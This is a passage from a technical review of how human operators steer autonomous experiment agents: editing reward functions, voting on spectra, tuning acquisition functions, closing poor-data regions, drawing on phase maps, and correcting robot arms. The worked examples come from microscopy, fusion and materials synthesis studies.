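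Kalinin mapped a recording of plasmonic particles twice, summing each spectrum first from 0.52 to 0.70 electronvolts and then from 0.8 to 1.0. The maps differ, so in his view the two bands are different scientific objectives. He also warns that a band is only a working definition of a target. Linking it to a particular plasmon requires a separate energy calibration and analysis, without which an operator trying to follow the edge plasmon may be following something else.

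Many candidates score almost equally, so even a small shift of the band can send the agent to a different cluster of points, as the one-step previews showed. If the best two candidates score 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change in the scalarizer can reverse their order, and the second may be on the far side of the image. Pratiush and colleagues suggest that the different paths would all lead to interesting properties, but they show only three steps for each of three bands.

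### Why the earlier spectra still count

The software can apply the new scalarizer to every stored spectrum, as it does for a preview, without sending the beam back. Suppose a stored spectrum from a particle's edge sums to 9 in the old band and 2 in the new one, while a spectrum from an interior sums to 3 in the old band and 8 in the new one. From these same two spectra, the model learns to favor edges under the old band and interiors under the new one.

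With deep kernel learning, changing the scalarizer makes the network retrain on the new values, which changes which patches it treats as similar. A jump in the learning curve right after the change may therefore come from the retraining rather than from a discovery.

The earlier choice of points is harder to undo. Pratiush and colleagues note that any intervention takes the run "off policy", meaning that the earlier spectra were collected under a different rule from the one the agent now follows. A surrogate model can still learn from them because it needs only pairs of patch and score, not the reason for each measurement. But if the agent took 40 spectra at edges, it has little data on interiors and may need to explore for a while before its predictions there are useful.

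Rescoring also depends on what the software saved. If it saved only the band sums, or if the detector never covered the new band, the operator has to start again. Even a saved spectrum may be too coarse. The spectra in Kalinin's recording are reduced to 100 channels, but the band sums he used as targets came with the original dataset, so sums recalculated from the spectra might not match them exactly.

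### Switching targets in a synthesis campaign

In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning*, Chang, Amsler and colleagues (2026) changed the reward during a real experiment. Their system, SARA-H, makes metal oxides by heating stripes of a thin film with a laser for up to a few milliseconds. It then uses X-ray diffraction to identify the phases (crystal structures) in each stripe, and a Gaussian process to predict how much of each phase will form at a given composition, temperature and heating time.

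The reward is the fraction of one phase. By default the agent works through a list of phases, trying to maximize the first in one iteration and the second in the next. The operator can add or remove phases. Each stripe updates the model for every phase, whichever one the agent was targeting, so all the earlier data remains usable when the list changes.

In a campaign on oxides of bismuth and titanium, the agent began with 12 candidate phases and ran for 45 iterations. The researchers then inspected the map and removed phases they judged impossible to make by this method. After 25 more iterations, they cut the list to three phases for the last 50 iterations. The system mapped wide ranges of conditions that produce two sought-after phases, δ-Bi₂O₃ and Bi₂Ti₂O₇.

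This was one campaign, with no matching run on an unedited list, so it cannot show how much the edits helped. Chang and colleagues also ran simulations, 500 for each basic strategy, in which an agent pursued either a single phase or a list of 12, four of which did not exist in the simulated material. They expect a list shortened by a human to perform between these two. That is plausible, but no simulation included a person shortening the list, and a person could remove the wrong phase.

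### Building a target from votes

A change of band or phase works when the operator can name the new target. Sometimes a scientist can recognize an interesting curve without being able to write a formula for it. *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system* presents a system for this case, called BOARS, which builds the reward from the operator's ratings:

1. The microscope images the sample and records spectra at a few random points (ten in the tests).
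2. The operator rates each spectrum as bad (v = 0), good (1) or very good (2). The first one rated good or very good becomes the target, T.
3. For each later spectrum S, the operator also sets a preference p between 0 and 1 for how strongly its features should enter the target, and the software blends the two.
4. The software rewards each spectrum for resembling the target, with a bonus for its rating.
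5. The agent picks the next point, and the software asks whether the operator is satisfied with the target. If not, the operator rates the new spectrum and the loop continues. If so, the agent runs alone from then on.

The blend in step 3 is a weighted average, where V is the sum of all earlier ratings:

T_new = [(1 − p)V·T_old + p·v·S] / [(1 − p)V + p·v]

If the earlier ratings add up to 3 and the operator rates a new spectrum "very good" with p = 0.5, the old target has a weight of 1.5 and the new spectrum a weight of 1, so the new target is 60% old target and 40% new spectrum. With p = 1, the new spectrum replaces the old target completely, however many ratings the old target was based on. A rating of "bad" leaves the target unchanged, so the operator cannot push the target away from an unwanted feature.

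The reward in step 4 is

Y = ψ(T, S) + vR

where ψ is structural similarity, a standard measure for comparing images, and R sets the size of the bonus. When the operator accepts the target, the software drops the bonus and rescores every stored spectrum as ψ(T, S). The switch is irreversible, which spares the operator from answering the same question after every measurement.

The researchers first replayed recordings of two lead titanate films, each with 2,500 spectra on a 50-by-50 grid. The operator rated ten random spectra, favoring hysteresis loops that looked symmetrical, and the agent then chose 200 more points. With an ordinary Gaussian process as the surrogate, the mean squared error of the final map was 0.059 on one film and 0.066 on the other. With deep kernel learning, it was 0.058 and 0.050.

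The true map in this comparison was the similarity of each stored spectrum to the target the operator had built. The errors therefore measure how well the agent learned the target, and would look just as good if the target had missed what the operator cared about. The operator finished the target before the agent chose its first point, so the replays did not test a change of reward during a search. Symmetry is also easy to express as a formula. The operator was looking for a similar response after positive and negative voltage, and a scalarizer could subtract one response from the other.

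For the live run on the atomic force microscope, the researchers still looked for symmetrical loops but deliberately voted differently on the second film. The map again showed high similarity along the domain walls, which suggests that the result does not depend on the exact votes. But nearly the whole map scored high, so the target did little to distinguish locations. The map also matched the image poorly. The researchers infer from this that symmetry depends more on defects below the surface than on the visible domains, though they did not image the defects.

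### Choosing between two plasma shots

Rating a single curve requires a stable sense of what "good" means. Comparing two results is often easier, and users of the Optometrist Algorithm only have to make such comparisons. It is named after the eye test in which a patient says which of two lenses is clearer. In *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment*, Baltz, Trask and colleagues (2017) used it on C-2U, a machine at the company Tri Alpha Energy that confined hot plasma for a few milliseconds at a time. No single number captured both the quality of the plasma and the limits of the equipment.

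C-2U had more than a thousand adjustable settings. The team, which included researchers from Google, grouped them into fewer than 30 combined ones and usually varied about 20. Each day began with repeats of a few recent shots, from which the operator chose a reference. The algorithm then changed all the active settings at once by random relative amounts:

x_new = x_ref ∘ (1 + ηg)

Here x_ref is the list of settings for the reference shot, g is a list of random numbers, η is the step size, and ∘ multiplies each setting by its own factor. The random numbers come from a distribution that occasionally produces a very large step.

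After each shot, an expert looked at a panel of measurements and judged the new shot better than the reference, worse, or "about the same", which meant a 50% chance of being as good if repeated. A shot that was better or about the same became the new reference. Accepting shots that are about the same helps the search leave a local maximum. The expert could also reject a shot with excellent plasma if its settings seemed likely to damage the machine, although the danger sometimes became clear only after the shot had run.

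The step size followed the expert's choices. Its logarithm rose by α when the expert preferred the new shot and fell by β otherwise. These movements balance when the acceptance rate P satisfies Pα = (1 − P)β, which gives

P = β/(α + β)

The team set β to half of α so that the expert would accept about one shot in three. The steps are too small when the expert accepts too many shots and overshoot when the expert accepts too few.

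Shots came about eight minutes apart, and the first analysis took several of those minutes. To avoid rushing before the next shot, the team prepared a decision tree of 512 shots in advance, and each of the expert's choices selected a branch.

In September 2015 the team ran 150 shots over seven days, plus about 40 to set references. They originally aimed to keep the plasma stable for longer and ignored ion temperature. During the search, the operator noticed that the plasma's total energy sometimes rose briefly, and the team began to pursue that instead. In the best shot, the plasma gained energy at more than 0.1 megawatts, whereas a typical shot lost 0.6 to 1 megawatts. This was the first net heating in the machine's history, and the heating beams were at their usual settings. At 1.5 milliseconds the ions had reached 680 electronvolts, compared with 370 in a typical shot.

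According to the paper's abstract, the energy loss rate fell by more than 50%. In the main text's calculation, the overall rate fell by at least 20%, from about 1,250 per second to 1,000 or less. The part of the loss that halved was the heat conducted away by electrons.

Changing the goal is very simple in this scheme. The fusion expert just started to prefer different shots, whereas BOARS has to rebuild its target and rescore its spectra. The fusion algorithm stores only the reference and the step size, so there was nothing to rescore. However, it also cannot find an earlier shot that would have done well under the new goal. Someone has to remember that shot, though the team's habit of repeating good shots on later days partly makes up for this.

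### Comparisons with a model behind them

*Preferential Bayesian optimization* combines pairwise choices with a surrogate model. The model assumes that each result has a hidden utility, and estimates it from the comparisons. One common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers result i to result j with probability

P(i over j) = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(uᵢ) + e^(uⱼ))

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two utilities. If they are equal, the choice is a coin toss. The agent then searches for the point with the highest predicted utility.

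Preferential methods seem to be rare on physical instruments. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites several hardware experiments that used subjective human feedback, but in these, people gave numerical scores and the software ran ordinary Bayesian optimization. One possible reason is that standard methods propose two or more new candidates for each comparison, which is hard to sustain if each one is a plasma shot. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) instead compares new candidates with existing ones, and also lets people answer that they have no preference. The Optometrist Algorithm had already done both without a model. Existing methods may also be rare because they struggle with many settings, which *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) attributes to searching the whole space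 at once. Its local versions did much better on benchmark functions and simulated control tasks, but were not tested on an instrument.

Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, bring comparisons to microscopy. The paper criticizes BOARS, which Biswas and Liu also worked on, for limiting human input to the early part of a run, although something new may turn up at any time. Having a person vote throughout would be too slow, so their new system, px-BO, does most of the voting itself. It compares each new spectrum with the best so far and with two random earlier ones. It predicts how a human would vote by using the utility of the measured point that most resembles the new one. Every few steps, an expert reviews the accumulated votes and reverses the wrong ones, and the software then recalculates all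 the utilities.

The researchers replayed two recordings of lead titanate for 50 steps each, looking for hysteresis loops with a large area and little noise. In one recording, the spectrum humans preferred came from a different place than the one with the largest calculated area, and its loop was much cleaner. In the other, the two spectra came from about the same place, and the preferred loop was only slightly cleaner. The comparison slightly favors the humans, who judged both area and noise, while the formula measured only area. A formula that subtracted a penalty for noise might have found the same spectra.

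On average, the expert reversed 16% to 25% of the automatic votes. Biswas and colleagues conclude that px-BO cuts human voting by at least 75%, but the expert still had to check every vote to find the wrong ones, so the saving in attention must be smaller. The expert made corrections most often early in the run, with later spikes when the agent encountered unfamiliar or better spectra, so the expert's input mattered most at unpredictable times. The system has not yet controlled a live microscope.

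### Expected results and unforeseen ones

An operator who can change the reward can also steer the agent towards the result they hoped for. If they expect symmetrical loops, they will rate them highly, the agent will find more of them, and the trace will make it look as if most of the sample produces symmetrical loops. The choice of locations creates this pattern, even though every spectrum is genuine. An operator can also try different energy bands until the map looks right, much as a researcher can try statistical tests until one gives a significant result.

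The BOARS votes show that an operator's judgement can shift within minutes. On one film, the operator rated the second spectrum "good" and the sixth "bad", although neither was symmetrical. The researchers consider this normal, because by the sixth spectrum the operator knew more about the sample and could be choosier. That may be true, but an operator who had grown attached to the emerging target would have voted the same way.

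How much harm this does depends on the claim. If the claim is that something exists, it matters little why the agent looked there. The expert's preferences could not have supplied the energy for the net heating in C-2U, which appeared again in a repeat on the same day and in two more three days later. The agent's reasons for looking matter much more for claims about how common something is or where it stops. Chang and colleagues set out partly to check a prediction that bismuth stabilizes anatase, a useful form of titanium dioxide, and they report evidence that it does. The diffraction patterns are good evidence that the phase forms under the conditions they tested. But an agent rewarded for making a phase collects most of its data where the phase forms well, so it provides less evidence about where the phase fails to form. The first 45 iterations, which covered all 12 phases, reduce this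 problem.

A fixed reward is also selective, since an agent oversamples whatever it maximizes, but the rule is set before the results come in. Choosing points by hand, the usual alternative in microscopy, is biased too. *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy* describes "strong operator biases" in current practice, in which researchers often analyze only the two or three best images from a day's work. Manual selection also leaves no formula for anyone to check, whereas software can log every change of scalarizer.

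The main argument for changing the reward is that a fixed one cannot account for something nobody foresaw. The fusion experiment is the best example. A reward for stability alone would not have directed the algorithm toward the brief rises in energy, even though the instruments recorded them. This does not prove that the team had to change the reward during a run. They could have finished the search for stability, noticed the rises in the data and started a second search with a new reward. On a machine that can repeat its shots, this would mostly have taken more time. At a microscope, however, the sample may be drifting or suffering beam damage, so a second run may not be possible.

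None of these experiments directly tests either side of the argument. The fusion team did not run a fixed reward for the same number of shots, and none of the microscopy studies gave the same sample to operators with different expectations. The two sets of BOARS votes led to similar maps, but both sets favored symmetry. Recordings with a spectrum at every point would allow a proper test, because researchers could tell operators different things about the sample beforehand and check the operators' conclusions against the full data.

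Using several rewards at once reduces dependence on the choice of any one. *Towards Self-Optimizing Electron Microscope* (2026) does this for tuning a microscope's lenses, where there is no agreed measure of a good image. The software treats different measures as competing objectives and finds the Pareto front, the set of settings at which one measure can improve only if another gets worse. The shape of the front indicates how much the result depends on the choice of measure, and the operator can take this into account when intervening.

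Operators who do change the reward can make the change easier to audit. Kalinin recommends recording the information available to the system at each step, the action it chose, the settings it actually used and what it observed. He also keeps the final evaluation separate from the controller. His study concerns automated decisions, but the same record could include each old and new scalarizer and the reason for the switch. The operator could also reserve some measurements for random points, which no reward has influenced. If a feature appears in 60 of the 90 spectra the agent chose but in only one of 10 random ones, it is probably much rarer on the sample than in the agent's spectra.

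## Changing how and where the agent searches

An operator who is happy with the reward may still want the agent to search differently, for instance to take more risks or to avoid an area where the spectra are bad. The agent can usually measure only a small fraction of the candidates, so which ones it chooses matters a great deal. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, estimate that a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 adjustable variables, and that researchers explore less than 0.1% of the feasible combinations because each trial can take days or weeks.

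The operator can change the search most directly by changing the acquisition function, which ranks the candidates. They can also add or remove candidates, or change what the surrogate model assumes before it has any data.

### The three formulas

Let μ(x) be the surrogate model's prediction for candidate x, σ(x) its uncertainty and a(x) the resulting score. The three acquisition functions from the microscopy replays then have these formulas:

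Upper confidence bound: a(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

Expected improvement: a(x) = (μ(x) − f* − ξ)Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − f* − ξ)/σ(x)

Maximum uncertainty: a(x) = σ(x)

When β = 0 in the upper confidence bound, the agent uses only the predictions to choose where to search. With a very large β, it behaves almost as it would under maximum uncertainty, which has no parameter to set.

In expected improvement, f* is the best value measured so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The formula averages over the model's predicted distribution of results at x. A result above f* + ξ contributes the amount by which it exceeds that level, and any other result contributes zero. When the operator raises ξ, a candidate that would probably beat f* by a little loses most of its score, while an uncertain candidate with some chance of beating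 f* by a lot loses less.

β is a pure number, but ξ has the same units as the reward. A margin of 0.08 may be sensible for a ratio of two peaks and negligible for a sum of thousands of detector counts. An operator who changes the scalarizer partway through a run may therefore have to reset ξ as well, unless the software rescales the rewards. The right β depends on how far the operator can trust σ. If a model reports only half its true uncertainty, setting β to 2 has the effect that 1 would have with an honest model.

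### A choice between two patches

Suppose the best value so far is 0.80 and two patches remain. The model predicts 0.80 for patch A, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.50 for patch B, with an uncertainty of 0.25.

| Acquisition function | Score of A | Score of B | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, β = 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
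| Expected improvement, ξ = 0 | 0.020 | 0.014 | A |
| Expected improvement, ξ = 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.009 | B |
| Maximum uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.25 | B |

With the upper confidence bound, the choice flips where the two scores are equal:

0.80 + 0.05β = 0.50 + 0.25β, so β = 1.5

With expected improvement, the choice flips at a margin of just under 0.02. Neither parameter affects this choice until it crosses its threshold, where a tiny change sends the probe somewhere else. Pratiush and colleagues show the same thing on their recording of nanoparticles by varying ξ and β and marking the next point that results from each value. Such a preview takes little computation because the predictions and uncertainties stay the same, so the software only has to rank the patches again.

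Now suppose the operator leaves β at 1 and sends the probe to B by hand. The spectrum there scores 0.55, and the model's uncertainty about B falls to 0.05. B's value is now 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 and A's is still 0.85, so the agent goes to A next, as it would have without the detour.

A third patch shows how this differs from raising β. Suppose patch C has a prediction of 0.45 and an uncertainty of 0.25, and the spectrum from B doesn't change either value. With β at 1, C scores 0.70 and the agent still prefers A. If the operator had raised β to 2 instead, the agent would have chosen B by itself, and afterwards C would score 0.95 against 0.90 for A. The agent would go on to C and then other uncertain patches until someone lowered β or the uncertain patches ran out.

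A policy change thus lasts, whereas a single execution intervention can affect later choices only through the data it adds. Sometimes those data are enough to change the course of the search. If B had returned 0.95, the model would have raised its predictions for every patch resembling B, and the agent might have taken its next ten spectra on those patches. The operator usually cannot know beforehand whether an intervention will have this effect, since the reason to visit B is that nobody knows its value.

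### Other controls, and what the software must redo

Random points are the simplest alternative to a formula. The operator can let the agent pick, say, every fifth point at random, or switch to random points for a while. This uses some measurements in uninteresting places but keeps the search from depending entirely on a model that may be wrong. Pratiush and colleagues also mention sampling chosen kinds of structure, lowering the score of areas the agent has already explored, and penalizing the time the probe takes to travel. They point out that such terms add parameters that someone must monitor and tune.

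Patch size determines how much of a point's surroundings the model can use. A patch 5 pixels wide has 25 numbers and one 10 pixels wide has 100, so a network built for the smaller patches cannot take the larger ones as input. If the patch size changes, the software has to cut up the image again and train a new model. Pratiush and colleagues recommend comparing patch sizes before the run with a variational autoencoder.

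Prior knowledge can enter the model through its mean. The Gaussian process described earlier assumes that an unmeasured value is zero until data suggest otherwise. A scientist who already has a rough idea of the answer can supply it as a function m(x), and the prediction becomes

μ(x) = m(x) + cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

where the m inside the brackets lists the function's values at the measured points. Far from any data, the similarities in c are close to zero and the model simply repeats the scientist's guess. Near a measurement, it corrects the guess by the amount the guess was off there. The scientist can also put knowledge into the kernel, by telling the model which points to treat as similar.

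Closing a region removes its points from the list of candidates, or sets their scores to zero.

| What the operator changes | What the software redoes | What becomes of the earlier spectra |
|---|---|---|
| β, ξ or the acquisition function | Ranks the candidates again | The model uses them as before |
| Share of random points | Nothing | The model uses them as before |
| Closed region | Removes candidates | The model uses them as before, unless the software also discards those from inside the region |
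| Prior knowledge in the mean or kernel | Refits the model | The model draws different conclusions from them |
| Patch size | Cuts new patches and trains a new model | Each spectrum belongs to a new patch around the same point |

### What off-policy data can still tell the agent

After any of these changes, the earlier spectra are off-policy data, just as they are after a change of reward. Pratiush and colleagues write that, after a change of patch size, the trace can "at best be considered as a new extended seed". The seed is the handful of points, usually chosen at random, that a run starts from. If the operator makes the change after 40 spectra, it is as if the agent were starting a new run with 40 points that somebody else picked.

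This is a mild problem for Bayesian optimization, because the surrogate model can still learn from the old spectra. Those spectra help least if the operator switches from a small β to maximum-uncertainty sampling to map the whole sample, since many of them will have come from a few promising places.

Old data causes more trouble in reinforcement learning, because the value of a situation depends on what the agent does next. Suppose an agent learned that taking an image is rarely worthwhile, but only because, under its policy at the time, it tended to move away before taking a spectrum of anything in the image. Under a policy that uses images better, that estimate is wrong, and the agent has to correct or relearn it.

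Off-policy data also make it hard to judge whether a change helped. If predictions improve after the operator raises β at step 40, the new β may be the cause, or the improvement may depend on what the agent learned in the first 40 steps under the old one. A run with the high β from the start would have collected different data. Researchers can separate these explanations on recorded data by running both policies from the same starting points, but an operator at a live instrument sees only one run.

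### Closing regions where the data are poor

Some regions can be closed to the agent's search without any loss. Yu and colleagues describe AntBO, an antibody design system that considers only sequences close to antibodies known to be workable. Many of the sequences that its acquisition function would otherwise rank highly have an impossible charge or a repetitive pattern that nobody can manufacture, so there is no reason to test them.

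On a physical instrument, it is often unclear at the start which regions are useless. Harris, Vasudevan and Liu (2024), in *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments*, propose that the software learn this during the run from a scientist's judgement of the raw data. They address scalarizers that return a number for every spectrum, even when the number makes no sense. One of their example scalarizers reads the wavelength of the highest peak in the light that a material emits. It returns 415 nanometers for one compound and 418 for another, so the model would treat the two as nearly the same, although one spectrum has a strongly lopsided peak and the other has a second peak on its shoulder.

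The Dual-GP method adds a second Gaussian process to the usual one that predicts the reward. The second predicts the quality of the data at each candidate point. Where the predicted quality is below a threshold, the software sets the acquisition function to zero. The agent still picks every point, but only within the remaining region, so the method is a form of policy tuning in which the human's scores change the search space.

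In an automatic version, the quality score is the similarity between each new spectrum and a clean reference spectrum. Harris and colleagues tested it on artificial spectra whose noise rose steeply over the last 30% of the range. An agent without the additional model took many of its 50 measurements in the noisy part because it sought out points with high uncertainty, while the Dual-GP agent learned to avoid that region. The automatic version only works if the scientist can say in advance what a good spectrum looks like.

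The human version is for cases where nobody can. Harris and colleagues again used artificial spectra, each with a single peak whose height followed

y = (A + Bx) sin(10x) + C

with A = 0.3, B = −1 and C = 0.5. For x between 0.3 and 0.6 they distorted the spectra at random, to imitate something unforeseen. The run went as follows:

1. The agent chose nine points by maximum uncertainty.
2. A human expert looked at the nine spectra and scored each from 1 to 10, where 10 is good.
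3. The additional model learned from the scores and predicted a score for every x.
4. The agent chose its next points only where the predicted score was above 3, and the software dropped the data it had already collected in the excluded region.

After 50 steps, Dual-GP had located the bad region almost exactly, placing it between 0.3 and 0.59. It also estimated A, B and C more accurately than an agent with a single model, which failed to recover the curve in the distorted part. The expert had to look at the spectra only about five times.

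The test favored the method in one respect, because Harris and colleagues had built the form of the equation into the mean of the main model, leaving only A, B and C unknown. The agent could work these out from the good data on either side of the closed region and then calculate the curve inside it without measuring there. Nobody has such an equation for most samples, so an agent that stays out of a region learns little about it.

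They then used data from an earlier autonomous experiment in pulsed laser deposition, in which a laser vaporizes material from a target and the vapor settles on a heated surface as a thin film. The agent had grown films of tungsten diselenide (WSe₂), about one layer thick, by varying the pressure, the temperature and the laser energy on each of two targets. The reward was the ratio of height to width of a peak in the film's Raman spectrum, which records how a material's vibrations shift the color of scattered light. The experiment succeeded, but the agent kept growing poor films in parts of the range that never produced a good one.

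To compare agents, Harris and colleagues treated the final model from that experiment as the truth and had each agent try to reconstruct it. The four parameters had 15 possible values each, giving 50,625 combinations. Each agent started from the same 10 samples and took 200 steps, which covers 0.4% of the combinations. The human input was a ranking of 108 Raman spectra from the experiment, and the researchers fitted a model to this ranking to predict scores. The Dual-GP agent could sample only where the predicted score was above 7 for the first 50 steps, and above 5 after that.

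The Dual-GP agent's error fell quickly within the first 50 steps, and its final map closely matched the truth. Random sampling was second best but still gave a poor map. The ordinary agent, which sampled where uncertainty was highest, hardly improved in 200 steps. It took most of its samples at high pressure and at the extremes of the two laser energies.

The ordinary agent failed because a Gaussian process tends to be least certain at the edges of the range, where points have neighbors on only one side. With 15 values of a single parameter, 2 of the 15 points (13%) are at an edge. With four parameters of 15 values each, about 44% of the combinations have at least one parameter at its lowest or highest value. An agent that seeks uncertainty can therefore use almost all of a small measurement budget on extreme conditions. Random points did better, which is a good argument for keeping them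 among the operator's options.

This comparison is a simulation that uses experimental data. Nobody grew new films or judged spectra during the run, and the ground truth was a model's estimate. The scores came from the same kind of spectrum as the reward, so "poor quality" and "low reward" probably meant much the same thing. The results still show how much a search can gain from staying within a region that a person considers worthwhile, provided the person is right.

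The method has no built-in way to detect an expert's mistake, because once the agent stops measuring in a region, no new spectra arrive from it to change the predicted score. This is most worrying in a case Harris and colleagues raise, where a scalarizer fails because the sample shows a new physical phenomenon. An expert who gives those spectra a low score because the scalarizer cannot handle them will close the most interesting part of the sample to further measurement. It would be better to change the scalarizer. Having experts give two scores would help, one for whether the measurement worked and another for whether the scalarizer describes it, so that only a low measurement score closes a region. A few measurements inside each closed region later in the run would also catch some mistakes.

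### Drawing on a phase map

A phase map shows the crystal structure that forms at each composition of a material. Scientists often know something about its layout, such as roughly where one structure gives way to another. Adams, McDannald and colleagues (2023), in *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping*, let scientists draw what they know for the agent working on the map. The study used recorded X-ray diffraction patterns from a thin film whose proportions of iron, gallium and palladium vary from place to place.

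The agent is based on CAMEO, a system presented in *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* (2020). CAMEO controlled real diffraction measurements, reportedly with a tenfold reduction in the number of experiments needed, and it could already ask a person for specific input. In the version by Adams and colleagues, the software sorts the measured patterns into five groups. A Gaussian process then gives, for every composition, the probability pₖ that it belongs to group k. The agent measures where the entropy of these probabilities is highest:

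H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If the model assigns 95% probability to one group and 5% to another, the entropy is 0.20. If it assigns 50% to each, the entropy is 0.69. The agent therefore tends to search near the suspected boundaries between phases.

The scientist can press a button at any time. The agent then finishes its current step and shows the latest map, on which the scientist draws a region that probably belongs to a single phase, a probable boundary, or a region of interest.

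A single-phase region or a boundary changes the kernel. Let g(x, x′) be 1 if two compositions are on the same side of the line and 0 if they are on opposite sides. The new kernel is

k_new(x, x′) = w₁k(x, x′) + w₂g(x, x′)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ express how far the scientist trusts the drawing compared with the model's usual assumption that similar compositions form the same phase. Adams and colleagues set them equal and call this 50% confidence. It is a strong statement, since any two compositions on the same side then gain as much similarity from the drawing as two identical compositions have in the original kernel.

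A region of interest changes the acquisition function but not the model. The software can multiply the score of every point outside the region by zero, which excludes those points, or add a bonus to the points inside, which still allows the agent to search elsewhere. Adams and colleagues demonstrated the first method.

The researchers tested the drawings of a boundary and of a single-phase region in 500 simulated trials each. Every trial started with five random compositions. The software then added the drawing, which was the same each time and resembled the true map without copying it, and compared the predicted map with the true one. The match was scored with the Fowlkes-Mallows index, which depends on how many pairs of materials both maps place in the same phase and is 1 for a perfect match.

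| Input | Median index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Boundary | 0.53 |
| Single-phase region | 0.56 |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the boundary made the map slightly worse. Judging from the test statistics, a randomly chosen trial with the region beats one without input about 59% of the time, and a trial with the boundary does so about 43% of the time. The preprint's abstract nonetheless reports "a significant improvement in phase mapping performance given appropriate human input". The abstract of the journal version, *Human-in-the-loop for Bayesian autonomous materials phase mapping* (2024), claims "an improvement", again given appropriate human input.

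These effects are small, given that a drawing based on the right answer ought to be close to the best case. One likely reason is that the trials compared the maps immediately after the drawing, before the agent had used it to choose any measurements. They tested whether the drawing improves the prediction, but not whether it improves the search. Adams and colleagues expect the effect on the predicted map to shrink as data accumulate, so an operator should use this kind of knowledge early.

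Drawing a single-phase region also affects the search in a way that the trials could not reveal. It lowers the model's uncertainty inside the region, and Adams and colleagues note that the agent becomes less likely to measure there. That saves effort if the scientist is right, but if the region contains two phases, the agent is less likely to make the measurements that would expose the mistake. An unsure operator could choose a smaller w₂ or have the agent check one or two compositions inside the region.

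Adams and colleagues also show a variant in which the scientist's drawing affects how the software groups the patterns it has already measured, so a line the scientist draws can put two measured materials in different phases. The scientist's opinion then influences how the software interprets the data as well as where the agent searches, and anyone who reads the final map needs to know this.

### Software that suggests when to change strategy

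All the changes so far depend on the operator noticing that one is needed. Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials* describes how a team led by the laboratory automated part of this job with a program it calls an AI adviser. The adviser worked in Polybot, a robotic laboratory that made and tested polymers that conduct both ions and electrons. Polybot deposited each polymer on a surface, built transistors from it and measured how well they moved and stored charge. Its algorithms varied the concentration of the solution, the temperature and speed of deposition, and the features of the surface.

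The adviser ran alongside these algorithms. It tracked the progress of the experiment, compared the algorithms' performance and sent what it found to the scientists over a live stream. The scientists made the decisions, and two of them changed the course of the study:

- The adviser detected that the improvements were getting smaller and suggested a different algorithm for choosing experiments. The scientists made the switch, and the devices improved significantly.
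- The adviser found that deposition speed had contributed most to the gains so far. The scientists decided to widen the range of speeds, which brought further gains.

Widening a range gives the agent new candidates and leaves the old data valid. The model has no measurements among the new candidates, so its uncertainty about them is high. An agent that favors uncertain candidates will explore them without further instructions, but one that follows the predictions alone may need to be directed to them.

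The study took 64 experiments, out of more than 4,300 possible combinations of conditions. According to Dailing, in *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*, the best polymer performed 150% better than those made by the previous leading technique. This result came from a working laboratory, whereas Dual-GP and phase mapping were tested in replays and simulations. However, the 150% figure compares two ways of making the material, and there seems to have been no parallel campaign in which Polybot kept its original strategy. Results improved after the switch, which suggests that the advice was good, but the original algorithm might also have found better devices if it had run for longer.

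Shrinking improvements can mean that the strategy is exhausted or that the material is already close to its best. Changing the algorithm is a reasonable way to find out, because it uses a few experiments if the material can't be improved much further, while staying with an exhausted strategy wastes the rest of the budget.

The adviser spares the scientists from watching constantly, but they now depend on it to detect problems, and it can alert them only to the patterns it tracks. Henry Chan, one of the lead researchers, told Dailing that the interaction is still "mostly one-way", in that the adviser provides information and the humans may act on it. If the scientists reject a suggestion because they know a certain temperature ruins the polymer, the adviser does not learn from their refusal. Chan wants later versions to learn from what people do.

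## Taking over individual actions, and what the agent learns from it

An operator can also overrule the agent one action at a time. At a microscope, the agent usually gains only one more spectrum from this. But in robot learning, when a person takes control of a robot arm, the software records what they do and trains the robot's policy on it, so one correction can influence thousands of later actions. Most of the evidence on takeovers therefore comes from robots that insert plugs, fold towels and wipe whiteboards.

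### From takeover to training data

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, describe the procedure for a robot arm that learns to push parts, such as computer memory modules, into their slots:

1. The policy receives two camera images and the arm's position and speed, and sends a small movement command ten times a second.
2. The operator watches. If the robot does something unsafe or unhelpful, the operator holds down a button, which pauses the policy.
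3. The operator moves the arm, either with a SpaceMouse (a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction) or by guiding the arm itself by hand.
4. The software records the images, the movements and whether the task succeeded, in the same format as the policy's own actions.
5. The operator releases the button and the policy takes over again. The software adds the correction to the training data, and learning continues.

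A person can easily push a robot arm faster than the policy is allowed to drive it. PAKT therefore applies the policy's speed limits while the person is guiding the arm. Trimming the movements afterwards would pair each trimmed action with the result of the faster movement the person made.

The device used to correct the arm affects how often the operator has to step in. Across four tasks, guiding the arm by hand reduced the cumulative count of interventions by 34% to 64% compared with a SpaceMouse, with about the same final success. One trained operator, who knew which device was in use, supplied all the corrections, and only the memory-module task was repeated with different random seeds. Improving the low-level controller, which turns commands into motor forces, also cut the count on the memory-module task with the SpaceMouse, from 8,780 to 5,205. Evidently, operators are sometimes correcting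 poor motor control rather than poor decisions.

### Four uses of one correction

Suppose the robot is lowering a memory module and drifts to the left of the slot. The operator takes over and moves it to the right. The software now has a record of the situation s, the robot's proposed action (left), the operator's action (right) and what happened next. It can use this record in at least four ways.

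| Use | Effect on the policy | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Action to imitate | "Right" becomes more likely in this situation | The human's action is good |
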